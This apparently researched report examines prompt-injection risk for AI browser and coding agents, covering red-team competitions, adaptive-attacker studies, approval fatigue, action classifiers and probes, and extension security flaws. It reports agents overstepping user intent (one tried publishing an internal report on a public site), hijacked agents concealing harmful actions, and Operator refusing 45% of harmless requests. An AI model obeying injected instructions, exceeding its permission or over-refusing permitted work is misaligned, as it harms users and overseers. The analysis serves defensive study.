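The closest example is Operator buying eggs without the customer's approval, which led OpenAI to tighten confirmations. This was a mistake rather than an attack. The customer was a newspaper columnist, and a company is likely to give his complaint more attention than it would give most subscribers'.

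The lack of user reports is unsurprising, because a person may never notice a successful attack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attackers usually had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it in its final reply. They did both 8,648 times. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an important deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise normal summary of the user's messages.

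Users can still help without reporting anything, if the developer monitors what their agents encounter. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed example. The researchers, most of them at Perplexity, started with web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them. The researchers added pages that contained suspicious phrases, removed duplicates and had three other models each vote twice on whether each page contained an attack. They kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes.

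By this standard, at most about one in ten of the classifier's alarms was real, which fits the earlier calculation about monitors that look for rare attacks. The researchers then replaced private information on the pages and, after further checks, had 32,187 real injections. They paired each attacked page with a copy identical except for the injection, which made it harder for a detector to succeed by learning what kinds of website attackers prefer.

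Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors on these pairs and some from an older collection. On HTML pages, the text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages, compared with 14.32% for GPT-6 Astra, and was also more accurate overall. It cost about 18 cents per thousand pages, at least a hundred times less than the leading models. Real use also revealed types of attack that the older collection lacked, such as fake policy updates. So deployment can produce better safeguards, although Chen and colleagues present these detectors as research and do not say that Perplexity has put them into its product.

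Anthropic has also changed a safeguard based on users' behavior and an internal log of incidents, rather than a reported attack. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97%. Such high rates suggested that many people had stopped reading the requests. Anthropic built a classifier to check actions automatically, and later used the same mechanism in Claude in Chrome.

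The contribution of paid attackers is much easier to document. Gray Swan organised the competition, with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000, which is less than $5 in prize money per successful attack. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 3.1% across scenarios where an agent operated a graphical interface.

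Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, to use in its defences. The competition has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on complete agent products, which should reveal more about the risk to users than attacks on a model alone.

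Judging by what companies have disclosed, paid and automated attackers account for most of the specific improvements. But Anthropic lists real-world monitoring among its three sources without saying how many attacks came from it, and OpenAI may have acted on user reports without mentioning them. Either company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing who found the attack behind each new test case and which safeguard changed as a result.

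The previews did help in another way, by letting independent experts attack the agents. Rehberger, a paying subscriber, could not have tested Operator if OpenAI had kept it inside the company. But this benefit comes from a few skilled people with access, not from thousands of subscribers, so a company could get much of it by inviting researchers before it invites customers.

### What adversarial training can't guarantee

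OpenAI wrote in its account of the Atlas update that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had issued a similar warning earlier that month and advised organisations to focus on limiting the damage.

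Adversarial training makes an agent less likely to obey attacks like those it was trained on, and perhaps some new ones. It can't guarantee that the agent will resist every attack, because the agent still has to read untrusted pages and decide which parts matter to its task. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who argues that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic", and that agents need clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow.

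OpenAI aims to make attacks harder to develop by finding and countering them faster. This is reasonable even if the problem has no complete solution. Whether it is working depends on how well agents resist adaptive attackers, who change an attack after it fails.

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this. Chen and colleagues first replayed real injections, unchanged, against seven models acting as agents. The attacks succeeded in only 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. They then let an automated attacker revise each failed attack, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

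The agents failed less often when the attacker wanted them to change something, such as a file or a message, than when the attacker wanted them to give a false answer. Sonnet 5 failed in 8% of the tasks where the attacker wanted a change, and GPT-5.5 failed in 29%. These failures are more worrying for someone whose agent can spend money or send email, so Sonnet 5's overall rate of 31% somewhat overstates the danger to that user.

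In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 mock web pages and tested 21 combinations of agent and defence. The defences included detectors that inspect the screen, guards that check each action and warnings in the agent's instructions. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise an attack for up to ten rounds. On average, about 92% of attacks succeeded, meaning that the agent completed the harmful step, such as typing login details into the attacker's page or downloading a file.

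Neither study measured the full set of safeguards in a commercial product, and Anthropic reports far lower rates for Claude in Chrome in its own tests. The automated attackers also got detailed feedback on their failures, which someone planting an attack on a public website normally wouldn't get. But an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account, as Rehberger did. The studies therefore give strong reason to distrust any repair that a developer has tested only by replaying the original attack.

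The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance that at least one attack succeeded rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for a hundred would have been about 99%. The lower figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks very consistently, but it still failed in most cases against a persistent attacker.

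OpenAI now offers Lockdown Mode for people who need stronger protection, a setting that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. It disables tools an attacker could use to steal data and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that it also removes agent mode. OpenAI warns that data could still leak through connected apps or undiscovered techniques.

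## How do users change what the agent can do and may do?

Lockdown Mode is for people who want their agent to do less. Many users instead let an agent do more without asking as they get used to it. Agents have also become far better at operating a computer. People's use of early versions clearly influenced what agents may do without asking, but there is little published evidence that this use made agents more skilful.

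### From 14.9% to 90.2% on OSWorld

OSWorld runs a script after each task to check whether the agent produced the right result. People generally score 70 to 75%, and agents went from far below that level to well above it in under two years. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 14.9% for Claude, almost twice the 7.7% of the next-best model working from screenshots. OpenAI's agent reached 38.1% in early 2025. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4% by September 2026. The highest score on the public leaderboard in August 2026 was 90.2%, by an agent from a company in Zhejiang, China, according to *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026).

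Because the script checks only the final result, an agent can pass after many stray clicks. Dong's version of the test divides just over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it. Common faults included clicking in the wrong place and taking actions unrelated to the current subgoal. In a browser where the user is logged in, an irrelevant click could do damage even if the agent finishes the task.

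Test scripts also fail agents that did the work correctly. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Qian audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The verdict was wrong in 23 of them, 16 because the checker rejected a valid result and 7 because the task was broken. An audit of failures can't find undeserved passes, so it doesn't show whether the scores are too low overall. A newer test of multi-step tasks, OSWorld 2.0, leaves more room for improvement. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports a best score of 73%, for an agent called Sai, compared with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

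Users had no part in teaching the first agents to use a computer. Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly Claude learned to use other software. OpenAI used public datasets and demonstrations by paid trainers to teach its model to read a screen and click accurately, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and recover from errors.

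Both companies asked for feedback after releasing their agents. OpenAI said Operator struggled with slideshows and calendars, and the company planned to use real-world feedback to refine the model. Neither company has published how much of the later improvement came from users.

Stronger underlying models and the developers' own training tasks probably account for most of the change in what the agent can do, though this is largely an inference.

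A developer can create thousands of practice tasks with automatic checks. A user's complaint that the agent ruined a calendar rarely includes the steps needed to train on it, but it may still help the developer decide which tasks to create.

### Operator's cautious start

OpenAI tuned the first Operator to be cautious, which helps explain why it refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. The extra caution made no difference on OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, which both models handled safely every time. On a harder set, Operator responded safely 92% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. OpenAI accepted a large loss of usefulness for a moderate gain on difficult cases, which is easier to justify in a preview for a small group than in a product for everyone.

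Operator also had to ask the user before finishing any significant action, and in OpenAI's tests it did so about nine times out of ten. Futurism objected at launch that this requirement undercut the idea of an agent acting on the user's behalf, since the user still had to check it for mistakes. The objection is partly about convenience, but frequent questions can also make an agent less safe.

### Do people read what they approve?

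People who have approved many harmless requests may start approving new ones without reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's evidence comes from Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer and originally asked permission before each edit or command.

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for these requests doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may do so because they want a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

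Anthropic's controlled experiment is much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, the automatic reviewer in a setting called auto mode.

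The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier stopped on its own. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, an even smaller share than they caught of the rest.

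Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached their fiftieth request may have been clicking fastest from the start.

The testers also had no code or data of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. A shell command is harder to understand than a request to spend $31 on eggs, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how many bad purchases a shopper would catch. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because people get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less.

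### How habits change with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of real Claude Code sessions that compared users by experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude's actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted Claude also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

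In the summary reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop Claude by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. This alone may explain some of the increase in interruptions.

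The study also didn't follow a random group of people, and those who stayed for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more to begin with. Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some users may just have been changing a setting they never liked. Anthropic raises this second possibility in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to pre-approve certain shell commands. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it can write. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules among OpenAI's own staff.

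If constant questions lead people to switch off the checks, the developer's real choice is often between an automatic reviewer and no reviewer.

### How automatic approval works

Anthropic released its automatic reviewer in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview for the Team plan on March 24, and the company made the feature generally available on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

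Anthropic uses the same mechanism in Claude in Chrome. Suppose a user asks Claude to send an enquiry through a plumber's website. When Claude proposes to type a message into the contact form, a classifier compares the action with the user's request before it runs. They match, so Claude types the message without asking. If Claude then follows instructions hidden on the site and tries to open the user's email, the classifier should find that this doesn't match the request, in which case the software blocks it.

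According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude still asks for the user's approval before it opens a financial site or takes certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file. Automatic approval is the default in the browser's side panel, but users can switch to approving actions themselves.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the Claude Code version in more detail. Routine actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without a check. For the rest, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step.

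The second look reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick decision alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

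When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

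In Claude Code, the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the content Claude has read. Claude's arguments therefore can't affect the classifier's decision, and an attacker's text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. In the browser version, the automated check also has access to the latest screenshot. It probably needs this, since a click at coordinates 640, 60 can't be interpreted without a picture of the page. But the screenshot may also contain an attacker's instructions, so the browser version lacks part of Claude Code's protection.

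### Permissions in Dots

OpenAI lets users set some of the limits on its agents, called dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Custom Rules, which record a user's preferences about what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check before a dot acts. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions.

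The limits are tighter when nobody has given the dot a task. It can look for ways to help, but only with tools that read from connected apps and can't change anything in them. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Asking before sending makes sense because the user has one finished document to read, and sending it can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

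ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced for Pro subscribers in the US in November 2026, has its own form of approval for purchases. A dot can prepare an order, but the user reviews the items and total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). The dot pays with a token that stands in for the card number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, confirms that the identity check applies to every purchase.

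A fingerprint confirms that the user is present, but the user may not have read the order. Approval fatigue should still be a smaller problem for purchases than for coding agents, because most people buy things far less often than a coding agent runs commands, and a total in dollars is easy to judge. This advantage would shrink if users handed over more of the purchasing process, as OpenAI expects them to do in time.

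OpenAI's workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that change data, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* notes that an agent's author can change this requirement. One employee may therefore decide how often an agent asks for approval before changing records that colleagues rely on.

OpenAI has published figures for a separate automated check in Codex, though not for the one in Dots. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The check approved 713 of them and rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions, and the other three reached a person.

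### What a human reviewer can still add

A person who reads every request carefully may do better than either company's classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a person and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

Part of the reason is that users know what they meant. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed and found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up some code, for example, doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would know this, but the classifier has to infer it from a few messages. The classifier also doesn't receive what Claude has read, so when Claude tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's name or made it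 up.

An automatic reviewer can also have a weakness that affects everyone who relies on it, whereas people make different mistakes. An attacker who finds a way past a widely used reviewer can try the same method on many users. OpenAI's testers misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. The reviewer also doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox.

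None of this helps when a tired reviewer approves actions out of habit. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argues that habitual approval isn't a meaningful safety control, and the experiment with 1,053 testers strongly supports this for coding. Evidence from real use also supports it, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic didn't report what share of all sessions in each mode was flagged.

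An agent probably makes better use of a person's attention by asking rarely, about things the person can judge, such as a finished invoice or an order total. A classifier can handle the routine steps in between. It is still unclear how often the agent should ask, because neither company has published an experiment like Anthropic's in which ordinary people approve purchases and messages in a browser.

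When an agent asks for approval less often, the developer also has less to learn from. Anthropic built its set of 52 real cases partly from sessions in which an employee had refused to approve an action. Each refusal recorded something a user did not want the agent to do. With automatic approval, fewer people see an action before it runs, so a developer that wants such examples has to find more of them after the harm is done or pay people to look for them.

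Users remain legally and practically responsible for an agent's actions even when a classifier decides whether to allow them. Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that this responsibility covers everything it does on their behalf, including purchases and messages that only a classifier reviewed.

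## Did Claude in Chrome become safer between pilot and general release?

Claude in Chrome, originally called Claude for Chrome, probably has the best public record of an agent's safety across a staged release. Anthropic published attack success rates when the pilot opened in August 2025, when the extension became a beta that November, and when it became generally available a year after the pilot began.

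The extension almost certainly became harder to hijack over that year. It is hard to say by how much, because Anthropic replaced its test three times. All the figures come from staged attacks, so they don't measure how often real users were harmed.

### From 1,000 testers to every paid plan

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list two stages between the pilot and the November beta. Anthropic dates general availability to August 26, 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began.

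| Date | Who could use it | What else changed | Attack success rate announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | | 11.2% with safeguards |
| September 16, 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue when the user switches tabs | None |
| September 29, 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs | None |
| November 24, 2025 | All Max subscribers (beta) | Scheduled tasks; approval of a whole plan at once | 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
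| December 18, 2025 | All paid plans (beta) | Recorded workflows that Claude can repeat | None |
| August 26, 2026 | All paid plans (general availability) | Automatic approval of actions that a classifier judges safe | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

The pilot grew tenfold in three weeks, while the latest published attack success rate was still 11.2%. General availability, by contrast, didn't open the extension to any new plan, since every paid plan had had the beta since December. It removed the experimental label and let Claude do more without asking. (Anthropic isn't entirely consistent even about the label, because its safety guide still describes the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser".)

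Anthropic also now lets Claude open financial sites if the user agrees, after blocking them during the pilot. A hijacked agent could therefore do more damage in 2026 than in 2025, which a falling attack success rate doesn't reflect.

### The pilot test

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases (roughly 29) without the new safeguards and 11.2% (roughly 14) with them. In one successful attack, the attacker posed as the user's employer in an email, asking for the mailbox to be cleared and claiming that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the new safeguards, it recognised the email as probable phishing and left the mailbox alone.

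A drop of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it's less clear how well the safeguards would have handled unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title or in invisible form fields. The success rate of these attacks fell from 35.7% to zero, but Anthropic had developed safeguards with them in mind.

All these tests used an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude worked largely without asking for approval. By default, pilot users had to approve high-risk actions such as purchases, so the 11.2% overstates the risk for those who read the requests carefully. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) acknowledged this but still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that ordinary users could be expected to make good decisions about such risks.

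Repeated attempts make his reaction easier to understand. If each attempt independently succeeds 11.2% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.112)^{10} \approx 0.70$$

At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 10%. An attacker can spread those attempts across ten people by putting an instruction on a public page and waiting for their agents to read it.

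### The November test

By November, Anthropic had a more demanding test, in which an automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining techniques known to work. Anthropic ran four models with no safeguards, with the safeguards from the pilot's launch, and with the improved safeguards it was about to release.

| Model | No safeguards | Launch safeguards | November safeguards |
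|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each row compares safeguards on the same model and the same test, so the table is much better evidence of progress than the fall from 11.2% in August to 1.4% in November. The launch safeguards made little difference against this attacker, while the November ones cut its success rate by about four-fifths. Choosing a better model helped less than the November safeguards did. Anthropic led with the result for Opus 4.5, but the extension had used Haiku 4.5 by default since October, and Haiku had the highest attack success rate of the four models.

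The 1.4% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, out of the 2,200 to 3,200 behind each figure, not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts eventually gets through. If the attempts were independent, that chance would be about 76%. If nearly all the successes came from one badly defended environment, it would be far lower in the others. Anthropic didn't publish the share of environments in which at least one attack worked, which would have shown which case was closer to the truth.

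Haiku 4.5 classified each attack as a success or a failure. Anthropic found that the model sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but almost never missed a real success, so the true success rates were probably a little lower than those in the table.

### How the probes work

The November safeguards included what Anthropic calls probes, which scan web content for injected instructions. Claude receives the content of a page or email as a tool result, meaning the software's reply to a request from Claude, and turns the text into long lists of numbers called internal representations. A probe is a small detector trained on those numbers to recognise likely injections. Because Claude computes the numbers anyway, a probe should need much less computing power than a second model that reads the whole page.

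When a probe detects suspicious text, Claude receives a warning to distrust it and, if necessary, check with the user before acting. The probe doesn't delete the text or end the task, so Claude can still fall for an attack that the probe detected.

By general availability, Anthropic had added the action classifier used for automatic approval. Probes check what Claude reads, and the classifier checks what it is about to do. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently. They act at different points, but one attack could still get past both. For example, a user might ask Claude to answer a supplier's email that politely steers Claude into mentioning a confidential price. The email contains no obvious command for a probe to detect, and the classifier may allow the reply because the user asked for one.

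False alarms also influenced the design. With Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic introduced safeguards that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. They may have let slightly more attacks through. In tests on Opus 4.5, attacks worked in 6 of 389 scenarios with the new safeguards and 4 with the old ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer false alarms are probably worth a small loss of detection, since users learn to ignore frequent warnings. Anthropic could measure the drop in false alarms properly only with people using its products.

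### One setup with three very different scores

Anthropic has tested Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards at least three times. The results make it hard to treat any single attack success rate as a property of the agent.

| When published | Attacks | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Automated attacker, 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios | 0.21% |
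| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red teamers | 16.7% |

Nine months after the first result, stronger attacks succeeded against almost the same setup one time in six. The highest attack success rate is about 80 times the lowest, although the agent had hardly changed. A reader who saw only the first two results might have concluded that prompt injection was nearly under control.

Some of the difference comes from how Anthropic ran the tests. In August, unlike in November, Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason at length before acting. This probably explains little of the rise, since in February extended thinking raised the rate for Opus 4.5 without safeguards only from 5.1% to 6.4%. The November test covered the Chrome extension, whereas the August test used the software of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic also stopped using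 Haiku as the judge, but Haiku tended to overcount successes, so replacing it should have lowered the later rate.

The attacks themselves probably matter most. An automated attacker that makes 100 attempts will produce many poor ones, which lower the average even if its best attempts are dangerous. For the newer test, professionals developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic chose the test environments from their work. An ordinary malicious web page would probably have a success rate below 16.7%, and a skilled attacker targeting Opus 4.5 itself might have a higher one.

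In August, Anthropic also reported that these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 with no safeguards. The November safeguards had therefore reduced the rate by less than one percentage point, though they had cut it by more than four-fifths in their launch test. Apparently, they were good at recognising attacks like the automated attacker's but almost useless against the professionals' attacks.

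### Comparing models and safeguards on the same attacks

The newer test offers a fairer comparison because Anthropic has used it on several models and generations of safeguards. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic and its red teamers built 129 web environments for the test, more complex than those in the previous one. The test includes ten attempts in each environment, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Anthropic kept the environments out of the models' training.

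The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with thinking switched on. The figures for Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 come from the August announcement, which doesn't give the size of its test. It seems to be the same test as the one in the Opus 5 system card, since the announcement reports 3.8% for Opus 5 without safeguards and the system card reports 3.7%.

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Probes and action classifier |
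|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% | Not published |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 1.16% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | Not published |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | Not published | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | Not published | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | Not published | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Not published | Not published | 0.3% |

The row for Sonnet 4.6 is the strongest evidence that the safeguards improved. For the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic reran the same attacks on this older model with newer safeguards, and the success rate fell from 23.6% to 1.16%, so a change of model or an easier test can't explain the drop. The newer safeguards could still suit these 129 environments particularly well, as the November ones suited the automated attacker.

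The models didn't improve steadily. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both did worse than the older Opus 4.5, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 4.7 because the professionals had developed the attacks against it. Also without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With the safeguards on, none succeeded against either model. A Mythos 5 agent therefore relies on the safeguards much more than a Sonnet 5 agent does.

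It isn't clear how much of the final result comes from the probes and how much from the action classifier, because neither the Opus 5 system card nor the August announcement gives a browser result for that model with the probes alone. This matters to people who approve each action themselves. Their agent still has the probes, but the published 0% applies to automatic approval, where the classifier also runs.

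A test built with outsiders also suggests that the models improved. Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers assembled 1,130 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. An attacker given 15 attempts would succeed 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, both without Anthropic's extra safeguards. The test didn't include the Chrome extension, so it doesn't show whether the product became safer.

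### What zero successes can establish

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments. This is impressive, but an agent with a real weakness can still get through a test of this size without failing.

If an attack's true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

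$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. After no successes in 100 trials, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%.

The August announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, but the system card for Opus 5 does. Ten attempts in each of 129 environments make 1,290 trials, which would put the upper limit at about 0.23% per attempt. That limit assumes the attempts are independent, and Anthropic's results suggest they aren't. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in 11 of the 129 environments. Independent attempts with the same overall success rate would have succeeded in about 40 environments.

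Counting environments is therefore safer than counting attempts. With 129 environments, up to about 2.3% of similar environments could contain a weakness that ten attempts would expose. Because of the same clustering, the earlier figure of 70% for ten attempts at 11.2% is probably too high for a typical target and too low for a weak one.

The pilot's result of zero on browser-specific attacks was probably much less certain. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attacks, but the smallest set that could give the original 35.7% success rate is 14 attacks, 5 of them successful. If the set was that small, a true success rate of almost 20% could plausibly have produced no successes.

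Small differences between models also mean little at this scale. If Fable 5 faced the same 1,290 attempts, its 0.3% attack success rate represents about four successful attacks, and the difference from Mythos 5, which had none, could be chance. Anthropic checked all of the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and judged them low in severity. The safety guide's claim that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed less than 0.08% of the time appears to rest on a single success in 1,290 attempts.

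The rule of three applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic considers the test generous to attackers, because they can tune their attacks to the test scenarios and try repeatedly, while a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. But the professionals worked against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused their attacks on newer models, so nobody in this test was looking for new ways past Opus 5 with all its safeguards on. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic warns that a model can do well against established attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. When it published the card, the company was still setting up a bounty for live attacks on Opus 5.

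### Security flaws in the extension itself

All of these tests measure whether Claude can be fooled by something it reads. An attacker may not need to fool Claude if the extension has an ordinary software flaw.

In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi Security had found a flaw, which it named ShadowPrompt, that let any website send Claude instructions as if the user had written them. The user only had to visit the page. According to BeyondMachines, the flaw affected every version before 1.0.41, which came out on January 15, 2026. The extension therefore had the flaw throughout its expansion from 1,000 testers to every paid plan.

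Better defenses against the attacks in prompt-injection tests would probably not have stopped this attack. Probes scan what Claude reads on the web, but the attacker's text arrived as a message from the user. A classifier that compares Claude's actions with the user's request would have treated the attacker's request as the user's.

Other researchers found that a second extension in the same browser could exploit Claude. The security firm LayerX discovered one such flaw, according to CyberScoop. Manifold Security reported two more and confirmed on July 7, 2026 that both still worked, months after it had first told Anthropic. One let another extension use a fake click to start built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. TechRadar gives its severity as 7.7 out of 10, or 9.6 if the user had let Claude act without approval.

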